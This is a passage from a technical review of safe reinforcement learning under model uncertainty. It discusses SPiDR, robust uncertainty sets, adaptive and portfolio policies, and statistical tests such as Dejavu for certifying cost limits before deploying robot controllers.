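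These conditions rule out both real outcomes that no simulator could produce and complete agreement between the simulators, but both happen in practice. If every simulator leaves out wind, they can all agree about where a drone will fly and all be wrong, in which case the variance and the penalty are both zero.

In an example from As and colleagues, plain domain randomisation fails because the simulators agree. A device starts in a neutral state and moves permanently to either a productive state, which yields a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 per step, or an idle state, which yields neither. With γ = 0.9, the expected discounted cost is 9 times the probability of reaching the productive state. Suppose the limit on this cost is 4.95.

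| Action | Probability in every simulator | Real probability | Simulated cost | Real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 4.95 | 5.40 |
| a2 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

Domain randomisation chooses a1, which earns the most reward and exactly meets the limit in simulation. In reality a1 breaks the limit, and the only safe policy is to always choose a2. All the simulators are identical, so changing the distribution over them makes no difference.

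SPiDR's variance is positive here because the simulators are random and their sampled next states differ by chance. If the productive and idle states have positions 1 and 2, the variance is about 0.25 for both actions. The penalty therefore acts like a fixed margin on the limit and does not identify the riskier action. Setting λ to 1.8 happens to give the safe policy, but a smaller value still allows a violation and a larger one leaves no feasible policy. Most physics simulators are nearly deterministic, so in robotics the variance mainly measures disagreement between models. In a noisy system, SPiDR also penalises ordinary randomness.

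Disagreement between simulators can still be a useful guide when they all share an error. In one test, As and colleagues trained a car on simulators that ignored the forces between the tyres and the ground, then tested it on one that included them. Only SPiDR met the limit among the methods they compared, probably because fast, sharp manoeuvres, where tyre forces matter most, also made the simulators disagree about the properties they did include. Plain domain randomisation broke the limit even after they widened the range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9.

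This was one of six tasks with simulated training and test environments, and SPiDR met the limit in all six. The test model was known, so As and colleagues could also compare the total penalty with the actual gap between training and test costs. The penalty was at least as large as the gap in every task. This comparison can't be made before deployment on a real system whose costs nobody has measured.

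### A race car and a walking robot

The hardware tests used a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot about the size of a dog. The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles or leaving its arena, and collisions at higher speed incurred a larger cost. The Go1 had to follow commands to walk and turn. It incurred a cost of 1 at every step in which any joint came close to the end of its range, where the legs can strike each other. After training every policy in simulation, As and colleagues gave each one five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

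On both machines, domain randomisation met the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the hardware, while SPiDR stayed within it. The result on the Go1 was the same with a different learning algorithm. SPiDR also earned more reward than domain randomisation on the car, because it drove more slowly and did not overshoot the goal. On the Go1, both methods lost a similar amount of reward from simulation to hardware.

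As and colleagues also trained the car with tighter cost limits of 7.5 and 0. This reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the original limit. With a limit of 0, the learning algorithm found no policy that met the limit in training. A tighter limit also imposes the same total margin however the car drives, whereas SPiDR's penalty falls mainly on the manoeuvres that the simulators predict poorly.

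On the Go1, RAMU followed the commands in 12 ± 4.8 per cent of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR completed every trial without falling. The result is weak evidence against risk measures, because RAMU ran with its default settings and trained in one nominal simulator, whereas SPiDR trained in many. As and colleagues suggest that the lack of domain randomisation was the main cause, and that the two methods could be combined.

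The small number of trials also makes rare failures easy to miss. A car with a 20 per cent chance of a serious collision on each run would complete five trials without one about a third of the time.

### Choosing the penalty weight

The theory does not give a usable value of λ, so As and colleagues tuned it on the real machines. They first measured the typical size of v in simulation and chose a range of λ that would make the penalty about as large as the cost. They then deployed a policy trained with the largest value and reduced λ until the real cost came close to the limit. On the car, they compared non-zero values from 45 to 65, and the policy with λ = 45 met the limit and performed well.

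With a large enough starting value, the first policy on the real machine is already safe, and the later trials serve only to recover reward. On this basis, As and colleagues describe the method as safe without any real-world data. But an engineer has to judge what value is large enough before seeing any real costs, and too large a value may leave no policy that satisfies the penalised constraint.

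Each trial with a smaller λ could also break the limit. The procedure stops when the cost is close to b, which leaves little slack for wear or a change of floor. Engineers who keep the policy that looked best over a handful of trials may also select one that was merely lucky. The hardware results show that a suitable penalty existed for both machines, but choosing one for a new machine without real trials would still depend on judgement.

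## What robustness costs in performance

A policy that must meet its cost limit in every model of an uncertainty set usually earns less reward than one that must meet it only in the nominal model. Researchers call this conservatism, and the word covers two losses. If the nominal model is right, the robust policy has given up reward unnecessarily. The robust constraint also rules out policies that would have met the limit in the real system. This matters even when the reward hardly changes, because an excluded policy may be the easiest to explain or to run on existing equipment, and because a large enough uncertainty set rules out every policy.

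### Reward and feasibility as the set grows

Suppose the inspection machine's failure probability p can be anywhere from 0.5 − r to 0.5 + r. To guarantee 0.1 visits at the worst value, 0.5 + r, the machine must attempt an inspection with probability x = (2/19)/(0.5 − r). The last column of the table gives the share of x values meeting the floor at p = 0.5 that the robust constraint rules out.

| Radius r | x | Reward if p = 0.5 | Worst-case reward | Policies ruled out |
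|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.211 | 1.900 | 1.900 | none |
| 0.10 | 0.263 | 1.877 | 1.854 | 7% |
| 0.25 | 0.421 | 1.810 | 1.727 | 27% |
| 0.35 | 0.702 | 1.701 | 1.541 | 62% |
| 0.395 | 1 | 1.600 | 1.382 | all but one |

The reward falls faster as the radius grows. If u = 0.5 − r is the lowest success probability in the set, the reward at p = 0.5 is 76u/(38u + 1). Near r = 0, increasing the radius by 0.01 lowers the reward by about 0.002. Near r = 0.395, the same increase lowers it by 0.030, 16 times as much, because x is inversely proportional to u and u is small there.

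No policy meets the floor when r exceeds 0.395, although a machine with p = 0.5 needs to attempt an inspection at only about one working step in five to meet it. Engineers cannot tell from infeasibility alone whether the floor is too high or the set too wide, but they can calculate the highest floor that the set allows, which is 0.049 visits at r = 0.45.

The loss also depends on the true value of p. If the engineers knew p, they could earn 1.9 for any p up to 0.895. The policy x = 0.421 earns exactly 1.9 at p = 0.75, so it loses nothing there, but at p = 0.25 it earns 0.173 less.

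If p can take any value in the interval, a stationary policy cannot avoid this loss. But many uncertainty sets also contain combinations of errors that are impossible or very unlikely.

### Every state at its worst

A rectangular set treats each state separately, which raises the two-mode device's worst-case cost from 5.01 to 10. With a cost limit of 6, the set would therefore rule out running the device, even though the device's cost stays within the limit for every possible value of its one unknown parameter.

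Independent errors cause a similar problem. Suppose a delivery robot passes ten doors, each shut with an estimated probability of 0.1, and each shut door adds 1 to the cost. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the upper end of its 95 per cent interval is about 0.2. The rectangular worst case sets all ten probabilities to that upper end at once, which gives an expected cost of about 2. But independent errors partly cancel, so the true expected cost would exceed 1.26 only about 5 per cent of the time.

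The direct remedy is a set that keeps the links between states, but finding a good policy for such a set can be NP-hard. Kitamura and colleagues note that researchers proposed s-rectangular and r-rectangular sets as less conservative alternatives that remain tractable. But Grand-Clément proves that when costs do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same worst case over an r-rectangular set as over the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains it. In that case, r-rectangular sets can be less conservative only if they use tighter ranges for individual states and actions, because the links between them do not change the worst case.

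Another remedy limits how often nature can depart from the nominal model. The "lightning does not strike twice" formulation allows at most k departures per run. With k = 3, the worst-case cost of the ten doors is 1.3. A program can solve such a problem by adding the number of departures so far to the state, which makes k + 1 copies of every state. If nature can raise the inspection machine's p from 0.5 to 0.75 for only one attempt per run, x = 0.346 is enough to meet the floor. The reward at p = 0.5 is then 1.841, compared with 1.810 when nature can raise p on every attempt.

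The assurance is weaker because any difference from the nominal model, however small, counts as a departure, and all ten real doors will differ a little from their estimates. The bound of 1.3 still holds if the errors total no more than 0.3, but someone has to justify that assumption. Grand-Clément also points out that the best policy in this formulation depends on how many departures have occurred, which a controller that observes only states can rarely determine. The policy x = 0.346 avoids this difficulty because it does not depend on the count.

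A generalisation called k-rectangularity covers many more ways of linking states, but can require up to k copies of each state. It too assumes that the controller can observe the probabilities nature chose. It applies only to fixed-length runs that never visit a state twice, and Grand-Clément considers it unclear how to extend it to endless runs.

### Nominal reward with a robust cost limit

The worst models for reward and cost may be impossible to encounter together, and only the cost needs a worst case to protect its limit. Engineers can therefore judge the reward in the nominal model:

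maximise J_r(π, P0) subject to the maximum over P in U of J_c(π, P) ≤ b.

Mankowitz and colleagues use separate backups for worst-case return and worst-case cost. In a method like theirs, a designer could replace the return backup with an ordinary one and keep the worst-case cost backup. The cost guarantee would be unchanged, because its proof doesn't involve the reward.

On the inspection machine with p between 0.25 and 0.75, both objectives select x = 0.421, because more attempts reduce the reward in every model. The predicted reward is 1.810 instead of 1.727, and the duality gap shrinks from 0.027 to 0.010. The gap does not vanish because reward and visits still depend on different values of p.

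The two objectives can conflict when the machine has another way to get inspected. Suppose it can call a technician, who always completes the inspection, but a step with a call earns 0.4 instead of 1. Calling with probability 0.105 meets the floor exactly.

| Policy | Reward at p = 0.25 | Reward at p = 0.5 | Reward at p = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own attempts, x = 0.421 | 1.727 | 1.810 | 1.900 |
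| Technician | 1.780 | 1.780 | 1.780 |

Using the technician is optimal under the fully robust objective because its worst-case reward is higher. Relying on the machine's own attempts is optimal under the nominal objective. These attempts earn 0.030 more than the technician if p is 0.5 but 0.053 less if p is 0.25. Both policies meet the floor for every p in the interval. Optimizing nominal reward is therefore reasonable when a year of low output is tolerable but a missed inspection is not. If low output could itself do serious harm, it needs its own robust limit.

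### Confidence regions wider than needed

General formulas for confidence regions have to work for every problem of a given size, so the regions they produce can be far too wide for a particular one. Suppose the engineers saw 10 of 20 attempts fail and want 95 per cent confidence. The table compares three ways of finding the highest plausible p.

| Method | Highest p | Reward if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
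| General formula for two states and two actions | 0.88 | 1.64 |
| Two-sided interval for p | 0.72 | 1.83 |
| One-sided upper bound for p | 0.68 | 1.85 |

The general formula allows for errors in every state and action, but only one number is unknown here. Allowing for error in that number alone recovers nearly three-quarters of the lost reward without any new data. The one-sided bound recovers a little more because a low p cannot violate the floor.

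Each narrower region gives up some protection. The intervals for p assume that nothing else about the machine is uncertain, and they are slightly too narrow because they rely on an approximation that is imprecise with only 20 observations. The one-sided bound gives no confidence bound on the worst-case reward, which occurs at low p. In larger problems, different policies are sensitive to different errors, so a narrower region has to bound the cost of every policy the optimiser might choose. A Bayesian region, which combines the data with prior beliefs about the model, can be narrower still, but its stated probability is only as reliable as those beliefs.

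### Worst models that change over time

Rectangular sets protect against a changing model. If the real system is fixed, this protection is unnecessary, and it hides what the controller could gain by learning.

Grand-Clément gives an example with two states, in which the next state is the first one with probability p, whatever the current state. At each step the policy bets on whether the system will stay put or move. A wrong bet loses 1, a correct bet on moving wins 1, and a correct bet on staying wins nothing. At γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy guarantees a return of −3.33. Another policy guarantees −2.66 by using a single observation. It plays the same way as the stationary policy for two steps, then always bets that p favours the state the system reached after the first step.

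If nature can choose a new p at every step after seeing the state, no policy can guarantee more than −3.33, because past observations give no information about the next step. Assuming a fixed model allows a policy to learn from them and guarantee more, but this better guarantee no longer holds if the system drifts. It is also harder to compute in general, because a fixed model links the states to one another.

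### Policies that identify the model as they run

An adaptive policy starts cautiously and becomes less cautious as it learns which model it is in. Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, trained such a policy on 2,048 simulated environments. One neural network takes recent transitions, with their rewards and costs, and summarises the environment as a short list of numbers, z. The policy chooses actions from the current state and z. Another network predicts the whole distribution of future costs, and the policy takes into account only the costs above the η-quantile, where η is a set caution level. At η = 0 the policy uses the average cost, and higher values give more weight to bad outcomes.

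At the start of deployment z is little more than a guess, so η is high. It then falls as data accumulate, on a schedule that Han and Feng calibrated in simulation. With N observed transitions and no extra caution, they bound the expected cost by

b + L ε(N),

where ε(N) is the expected error in z and L is the largest rate at which that error can raise the cost. The limit holds if the extra caution lowers the cost by at least L ε(N).

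The policies were tested in 64 new simulated environments. In one task a robot had to reach goals while avoiding hazards, and in the other an automated car followed a human driver.

| Method | Navigation reward | Navigation cost (limit 10) | Driving reward | Driving cost (limit 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive policy | 49.6 | 8.9 | 365 | 16.8 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 | 11.2 | 280 | 18.5 |
| Domain randomisation | 83.2 | 35.9 | 405 | 21.6 |
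| Training on perturbed observations | 12.9 | 24.1 | 366 | 27.8 |
| Nominal training | 91.4 | 29.6 | 284 | 31.0 |

Only the adaptive policy met both limits. It also earned more than SPiDR on average, although the driving rewards varied too much (by ±160 or more) to show a clear difference. The robust baseline guarded against errors in what the agent observes rather than in how the system responds, so the comparison does not include an RCMDP method.

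The main risk comes before identification is complete. When Han and Feng removed the cautious start, the cost in the navigation task exceeded the limit at first and fell below it only as data accumulated. Their theorem guarantees a safe caution level only after some minimum number of transitions, so it does not cover the earliest ones, which count most in a discounted cost. It also assumes that the real environment lies within the training distribution and does not change. They suggest that a future version should detect sudden changes, such as a dry road becoming icy.

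Whether learning helps depends on how quickly the evidence arrives. On the inspection machine, three-quarters of the discounted weight falls on the first two steps, and even after five attempts, a majority vote between p = 0.25 and p = 0.75 would be wrong 10 per cent of the time. Extra attempts both help to meet the floor and reveal p, so caution also helps with learning here. In other systems learning requires risk, as when a car has to brake hard to find out how slippery the road is.

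### Portfolios of policies

A portfolio is a simpler form of adaptation. Engineers prepare a few policies in advance, each suited to part of the uncertainty set, and the controller chooses among them during deployment. If the inspection machine's controller knew which part of the interval from 0.25 to 0.75 contained p, two policies would raise the guaranteed reward from 1.727 to 1.833. Three would raise it to 1.859 and ten to 1.889, so the first few policies provide most of the benefit.

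Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found the same pattern in larger problems without a cost limit. They measured regret, the largest gap in any one model between the best possible reward and the reward of the portfolio's best policy. Their method divides the range of the unknown parameters into 100 cells, finds the best policy for the middle of each cell, groups policies with similar regrets and keeps one from each group.

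| Policies in the portfolio | Regret, drone flight | Regret, data-centre cooling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.126 | 14.28 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 3.86 |
| 5 | 0.015 | 2.79 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.80 |

The drone figures are differences in the discounted probability of landing, for the largest of three versions of that problem. Building the portfolios for these two problems took 39 and 46 minutes on a laptop. The regrets are estimates from 1,000 sampled models, so the true worst cases may be larger. Certifying a portfolio exactly is much harder. Engelen and colleagues prove that even with an (s,a)-rectangular set, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial inequalities holds for all real numbers.

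These figures are for a controller that already uses the best policy in the set. In the data-centre problem, Engelen and colleagues also tested a method that searches for this policy by trial and error. With ten policies to choose from, the method had identified the best one in only about half the tests after 10,000 trials of 100 steps each, although the policy it recommended was almost as good.

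Trying out a policy can itself violate the constraint. The inspection machine's two-policy portfolio consists of x = 0.243 for p up to 0.567 and x = 0.421 for higher values. If p is 0.75 and the controller tries x = 0.243, it makes 0.059 visits instead of 0.1. It could avoid this by starting with x = 0.421 and switching only once the data rule out high values of p. Alternatively, every policy in the portfolio could satisfy the robust constraint over the whole set, which makes experimenting safe but means that choosing well can only improve reward.

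### Enlarging the set gradually in training

Some of the reward lost to large uncertainty sets comes from poor training. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) trained simulated robots using KL balls as uncertainty sets, with no cost limit. They compared a large fixed radius with one that grew during training, and with PPO, a standard non-robust algorithm. They tested the robots by randomly changing their physical properties by up to 10 or 50 per cent.

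| Robot and change | Standard PPO | Fixed radius | Growing radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
| Walker, 50% | 611 | 293 | 636 |
| Hopper, 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 |
| Hopper, 50% | 416 | 267 | 474 |

On these robots, the policy trained with a large fixed radius did worse than the ordinary policy even under the changes it was meant to withstand. On a third robot, a simulated cheetah, it did slightly better. Satheesh and colleagues report that the growing radius raised the average return under perturbations by 24.1 per cent across their experiments.

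The schedule enlarges the uncertainty set more slowly when the worst-case average rises faster with the radius. For a KL set, this rate of increase is the optimal η in the dual formula. In the earlier three-state example, η was about 8.6, so increasing the radius from 0.10 to 0.11 would raise the worst-case future cost by about 0.09.

The parameter α sets how strongly the radius is pulled towards its target. An opposing force makes the radius settle below the target by about γη/(2α(1 − γ)), with η averaged over the states the policy visits. This may be a sensible compromise for reward alone. With a cost limit, however, training would enforce the limit only over a smaller set than intended, so engineers would have to check the final policy's worst-case cost at the full radius.

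### Choosing the radius

Engineers who favour a wide set argue that if a limit is worth imposing, keeping it justifies a loss of reward. The loss can be small at moderate radii. On the inspection machine, a radius of 0.1 reduces the reward by 1.2 per cent, whereas the nominal policy would fall 19 per cent short of the required visits at p = 0.6. Robustness can even raise the reward in a changed system, as it did on average in Mankowitz and colleagues' perturbed tests.

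The opposing argument is that an uncertainty set that is too wide produces policies that nobody will deploy, and that a less protected policy may then be used instead. Han and Feng saw agents trained with SPiDR sometimes stop altogether to avoid incurring costs. Larger radii also made the mountain-car policies of Ma and colleagues too cautious. The walker and hopper results also support this argument, but the growing radius did well on the same robots, so those results are stronger evidence against the training method than against robustness. All this evidence concerns reward in simulation. The experiments did not examine whether organisations reject cautious policies or what they use instead.

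Much of the disagreement depends on what the limit represents. If it stands in for a price, such as the cost of extra energy, a designer can weigh the likely violations against the lost reward and accept a smaller uncertainty set. If it marks harm that no reward can justify, the set's radius should depend only on what the evidence allows P* to be, because shrinking the set until the reward looks acceptable would remove the protection.

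More data from the real system can ease the conflict between robustness and performance, especially when the problem is close to infeasible. When half the attempts fail, about 8 observations give the inspection machine a radius of 0.35, and about 31 halve it to 0.175. Those 23 extra observations raise the reward at p = 0.5 from 1.701 to 1.850, which recovers three-quarters of the reward lost to robustness.

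## Testing a policy on the real system before deploying it

A policy that meets its limit in every model in U can still cause harm once deployed. Testing it on data from the real system can catch some of the ways this happens.

| What a robust guarantee leaves open | Can a test on real data catch it? |
|---|---|
| The deployment model P* lies outside U | Yes, because the data come from P* |
| The cost function misses the harm | No, because the test adds up the same costs |
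| A single run costs far more than the average | Only if the test looks at individual runs |
| Conditions change later | No, because the data describe the past |

The third gap exists because the limit applies only to the average cost over runs. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a high-probability safety theorem doesn't change this, because it bounds the probability that the expected cost is within the limit, not the probability that a particular run's cost is.

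Engineers who care about individual runs can record whether each run's cost exceeds a threshold. If 59 runs in a row stay below it, then at 95 per cent confidence no more than 5 per cent of all runs exceed it. This does little to limit the mean cost if a bad run can cost 100, since 5 per cent of runs could then add 5 to the mean. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) notes that bounding the mean requires the size of each cost and takes more runs.

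The tests in this section take such data from runs of a policy already known to be safe, because the new policy may be unsafe to run on the real system.

### Judging a candidate from another policy's runs

Suppose a safe incumbent policy π already controls the system and engineers want to replace it with a candidate π'. The probability of a run is the product of the starting probability, the action probabilities and the transition probabilities. Dividing its probability under π' by its probability under π cancels everything except the action probabilities, which the engineers know. The candidate's expected cost is therefore

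J_c(π', P*) = E_π[ Σ_t γ^t w_t c_t ], where w_t = Π_{i≤t} π'(a_i | s_i)/π(a_i | s_i),

and the expectation is over runs of the incumbent on the real system. This is per-decision importance sampling. It needs no simulator and no estimate of P*.

Suppose the incumbent policy on the inspection machine attempts an inspection with probability 0.5 at each working step, and the candidate does so with probability 0.25. In a simulator with p = 0.5, the candidate makes 0.118 discounted visits, which meets the floor of 0.1, but the real machine has p = 0.75. In the incumbent's runs, each attempt halves the weight, and each working step without an attempt multiplies it by 1.5. A visit that follows one step without an attempt and one successful attempt has a weight of 0.75. Over many runs the weighted visits average 0.061, so the engineers learn, without running the candidate or estimating p, that it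 would miss the floor.

With a limited number of runs the average is uncertain, so a test needs a confidence bound. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes such a test for rewards. The method uses a fifth of the data to choose one candidate and the rest to compute a lower bound on its return. It outputs the candidate only if the bound is above a chosen level. The split matters because testing two candidates on the same data and keeping whichever passes can double the probability of error.

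Thomas and colleagues compared a strict bound with two approximate ones. On the mountain car, a standard test problem, the strict bound needed 900 runs to find a better policy, or 400 with a more careful search for candidates. The approximate bounds needed less data, and the better one could certify improvements from as few as 50 runs. Each test was allowed to pass a bad policy 5 per cent of the time, but this happened in fewer than 0.6 per cent of cases with every bound.

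A cost limit calls for an upper bound instead, and importance sampling can make that bound too low. If the incumbent never takes an action that the candidate takes, its runs contain no data on what follows that action, so the weighted average underestimates both reward and cost. The low cost estimate can let an unsafe candidate pass, whereas the low reward estimate only makes the test more cautious.

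The paper also understated the risk of repeated testing. It bounded the probability of accepting at least one bad policy in k tests by 2δ, where δ is the error probability of each test. *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) corrected the bound to kδ. At δ = 0.05, this reaches 1 after 20 tests, so it no longer guarantees anything.

### Dejavu's test

Tangri and Calliess designed a method called Dejavu for an unlimited series of such tests, with candidates trained in a simulator. Each test works as follows:

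1. Train a candidate in the simulator, starting from the incumbent and penalising its KL divergence from it. Then freeze the candidate.
2. Compute a weighted cost for every stored real run of the incumbent.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the candidate's real expected cost. If it is within the limit, deploy the candidate as the new incumbent and start a new store of runs.
4. Otherwise, collect another batch of the incumbent's runs and return to step 2. Refuse the candidate once the data budget is used up, or earlier if it seems unlikely to pass.

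After a refusal, the stored runs remain available for the next candidate.

The weighted cost of a run of H steps is

X = Σ_{t<H} γ^t min(w_t, ρ_max) c_t.

The ceiling ρ_max keeps X between 0 and a known maximum R, which the confidence bound requires. Clipping the product w_t loses less than clipping each step's ratio before multiplying, because large and small ratios can offset each other before the product is clipped. If each ratio had a ceiling of 1, the statistic could not measure any of the cost that the candidate adds to the incumbent's.

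Stopping after H steps also leaves out later costs, so the test adds their largest possible total, γ^H c_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and costs of at most 1 per step, this total is 0.004 for H = 1,000 but 36.6 for H = 100. Short recordings are therefore practical only if the task ends when the recording ends.

An ordinary confidence bound is valid for a number of runs fixed in advance. If engineers checked one after every batch and stopped as soon as it fell below the limit, they would pass candidates slightly above the limit far more often than the stated error probability. Dejavu uses a bound that holds at every sample size at once, and it comes from an imaginary betting game. Let m = b/R be the limit on the scale from 0 to 1, ignoring the truncation term, and let Y = X/R. The gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the candidate's mean cost is below the limit. Run n changes the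 capital to

K_n = K_{n−1} (1 + λ_n (m − Y_n)),

where the stake λ_n depends only on earlier runs. If the candidate's mean cost is at or above the limit, the bets are at best fair, so the capital does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then says that the probability of its ever reaching 1/α is at most α. The candidate passes when the capital reaches 1/α.

With R = 10, b = 2 and α = 0.05, for example, Dejavu's rule limits the stake to 0.625 so that no run can lose more than half the capital. At that stake, a run with a weighted cost of 1 multiplies the capital by 1.06, while one with a weighted cost of 10 halves it. If every run had a weighted cost of 1.5, the capital would pass 20 after 98 runs.

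### An error budget for an unlimited series

Because error probabilities add up over tests, Dejavu divides a total error budget α among successive incumbents. The first gets α/2, the second α/6, the third α/12 and so on, so the shares never sum to more than α. Each share covers all the candidates tested against that incumbent.

With α = 0.075, as in the experiments, the first incumbent's share is 0.0375. The first test gets half of this, an error level of 0.019. If the candidate fails, the second test gets 0.009 and the third 0.003. If the first candidate passes, its 0.019 is added to the next incumbent's first test, which then has a level of 0.027. Passing the level on is valid because a safe promotion uses up none of the permitted error, and after an unsafe one the failure has already happened. If every candidate passes, the level approaches about 0.048 instead of shrinking towards zero.

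Let α_0 be the permitted probability that the very first policy is unsafe. The theorem states that

Pr( some deployed policy has J_c(π, P*) > b ) ≤ α_0 + α,

however many tests there are and however inaccurate the simulator is. It assumes the following:

- The cost of each step lies between 0 and a known maximum.
- No cumulative weight w_t ever exceeds the ceiling ρ_max.
- Nobody trains or chooses a candidate using the current incumbent's real runs or test results.
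- The first policy is safe, or its own real runs have confirmed this with an error probability of at most α_0.
- Runs are independent, with a fixed distribution of starting states and fixed dynamics.

Under the third assumption, engineers cannot respond to a refusal by tightening the training limit according to how far the candidate missed and then testing again on the same runs. They also cannot use those runs to correct the simulator. They may use data from earlier incumbents, or set aside some current runs for training, as Thomas and colleagues did.

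The second assumption did not strictly hold in Tangri and Calliess's experiments. Without clipping, the weights average exactly 1 at every step. The clipped weights averaged 0.80, 0.92 and 0.98 in the three experiments, so the estimate omitted part of the candidate's cost. If costs were unrelated to the weights, an average of 0.80 would make the estimate 20 per cent too low, and a candidate with a true cost of 6.25 could pass a limit of 5. In the worst case, if the average were 0.80 at every step, the estimate could omit a cost of as much as 20.

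### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends mainly on the candidate's slack s, the amount by which its mean weighted cost lies below the limit. Let σ² be the variance of X, and write Γ = R − b and κ = (R + Γ)/(2Γ). Without truncation error, the average number of runs needed to pass is at least

2 ln(1/α) · max{ (1 + σ²/s²)/κ, Γ/s }.

With the best fixed stake for that candidate, it is at most

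4 (ln(1/α) + ln κ) · max{ 1 + σ²/s², Γ/s }.

The term Γ/s arises because one very costly run could wipe out much of the capital, so the stakes have to stay small. The term σ²/s² reflects ordinary noise. For R = 10, b = 2, σ² = 1 and α = 0.05, Γ is 8 and κ is 1.125, which gives these figures:

| Slack | Lower bound on average runs | Upper bound with the best fixed stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 96 | 199 |
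| 0.25 | 192 | 399 |
| 0.1 | 538 | 1,258 |
| 0.05 | 2,136 | 4,994 |

Halving the slack from 0.5 to 0.25 doubles both bounds. Below a slack of about 0.12, the noise term is larger, and halving the slack roughly quadruples the bounds. Making the error level α stricter has a much smaller effect. At a slack of 0.5, reducing α from 0.05 to 0.005 raises the lower bound only from 96 to 170.

Engineers can't choose the best fixed stake, because it depends on the unknown slack and variance. Dejavu sets its stakes from earlier runs instead. The lower bound still applies, but Tangri and Calliess do not prove an upper bound for these stakes, so a real test may take more runs than the last column shows.

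The range can also be much larger than 10. In one of the experiments, costs of up to 1 per step, a discount factor of 0.99 and a ceiling of 2.72 on the weights give R = 272, while the cost limit is only 5. At the first test's error level, a candidate with a slack of 1 would need more than 2,100 runs on average, but each test could collect only 1,024. The slack must be at least 2.1, which means a cost below 3, for the average to fall within that budget.

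### Three optimistic simulators

Tangri and Calliess tested Dejavu on three simulated tasks, each with a separate "real" environment that was harder to control safely than the one used for training:

- A two-legged running robot incurred a cost whenever it ran faster than 3.21 metres per second. Its real motors were 10 to 30 per cent stronger than in training.
- A robot had to reach a goal without entering any of 16 hazard regions. Its real motors were also stronger, and they responded one step late.
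- An agent had to cross a small frozen lake without stepping on icy tiles. Its moves succeeded half the time in training but only 30 to 40 per cent of the time in reality.

Every method started from the same safe policy and ran with 20 random seeds per task. The permitted probability of ever deploying an unsafe policy was 10 per cent.

| Method | Real data used | Kept the limit? | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
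| CPO, trained on the real system | 10 million steps, or 1 million on the lake | Often not | Highest |
| Dejavu | 9.6, 8.7 and 0.8 million steps on average | Yes, within the permitted error | Highest of the safe methods |
| SPiDR | None, apart from tuning | Yes | Lower than Dejavu's |
| High-confidence policy improvement | About the same as Dejavu | Yes | Barely above the starting policy's |

The comparison with high-confidence policy improvement does not isolate the effect of the test. That method had to find its candidates with a single CPO step on a fifth of the real runs, whereas Dejavu trained each candidate for about 4 million simulated steps. Its error level was also 0.075 per test, which adds up to 2.25 over the 30 tests it could run in the two robot tasks.

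SPiDR penalises actions whose results the simulators disagree about. Tangri and Calliess chose its penalty weight separately for each task, by training with four or five values and checking the results in three versions of the real environment. They did not count these trials as real data, so SPiDR appears to need none. Dejavu used the same settings for its KL penalty and weight ceiling throughout, after tuning on a different problem.

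Twenty seeds are also too few to confirm a guarantee that a method fails at most 10 per cent of the time. Even with no failures in 20 seeds, its failure rate could be as high as 14 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

### Candidates with slack

A test checks the policy that engineers intend to deploy, which a guarantee about a training method may not do. In one task in *Certified Safety Curation*, five policies were trained by the same method from different random seeds. Three had costs between 4.7 and 7.3, but the other two had costs of 27.6 and 59.1. The paper certified the safety of its training data, but the certificate did not identify the two high-cost policies. Statistics about the selected data were only weakly related to a policy's cost, so the only reliable check was to run each policy.

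But a test can only pass a candidate that has slack, and ordinary constrained training tends to leave none. On the inspection machine, the nominal optimum for p = 0.5 makes exactly 0.1 visits, which is the floor. Even if the simulator is perfect and the policy is therefore safe, no amount of data can reliably show that it meets the floor. If the simulator underestimates the cost, a candidate that uses the whole cost limit in simulation is unsafe, and the test should reject it.

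Robust training provides the missing slack. The policy that guarantees the floor for every p from 0.25 to 0.75 makes 0.19 visits at p = 0.5, well above the floor. In the earlier numerical example, increasing a candidate's slack from 0.1 to 0.5 reduces the minimum number of runs needed on average from 538 to 96. Tangri and Calliess note that any robust method can supply candidates for Dejavu, although their experiments used ordinary constrained training. The advantage is smaller if robust training moves the candidate far from the incumbent, because the weights then vary more.

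Testing also makes it less risky to train with a smaller uncertainty set. If the set leaves out the real system and this makes the candidate unsafe, the candidate will probably fail the test and the incumbent will stay in place. The engineers lose the data and part of the error budget, but they don't need a set wide enough to cover every error they can imagine.

### No safe incumbent

No test of this kind is possible until a first policy has run on the new machine. In the two robot tasks, Tangri and Calliess trained the first policy in simulation under much stricter limits, 0.5 and 1 instead of 5 and 8. They chose these limits by trying policies in the most adverse version of the real environment, which is a form of robust design. They then ran the chosen policy 256 times in the real environment to confirm that it was safe. Only the policy's conservative training would have protected a real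 machine during those runs.

The incumbent also has to randomise. If it always chooses the same action in a given state, its runs provide no data on the other actions. Many existing controllers are deterministic, so engineers would have to add some randomness and then check that the altered controller is still safe.

When no test is possible, a policy can still have a rule for stopping. Goel and colleagues study a policy that learns from an expert's demonstrations in a training environment and then runs in a new one with different dynamics. The policy compares its next action with the choices of several other policies that fit the demonstrations equally well, and stops at the first disagreement. The method needs recordings of the states the expert visits in the new environment, but not of the expert's actions. It also assumes that stopping is harmless, which is plausible for a car that can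 pull over but not for an aircraft in flight.

### Long runs and unfamiliar actions

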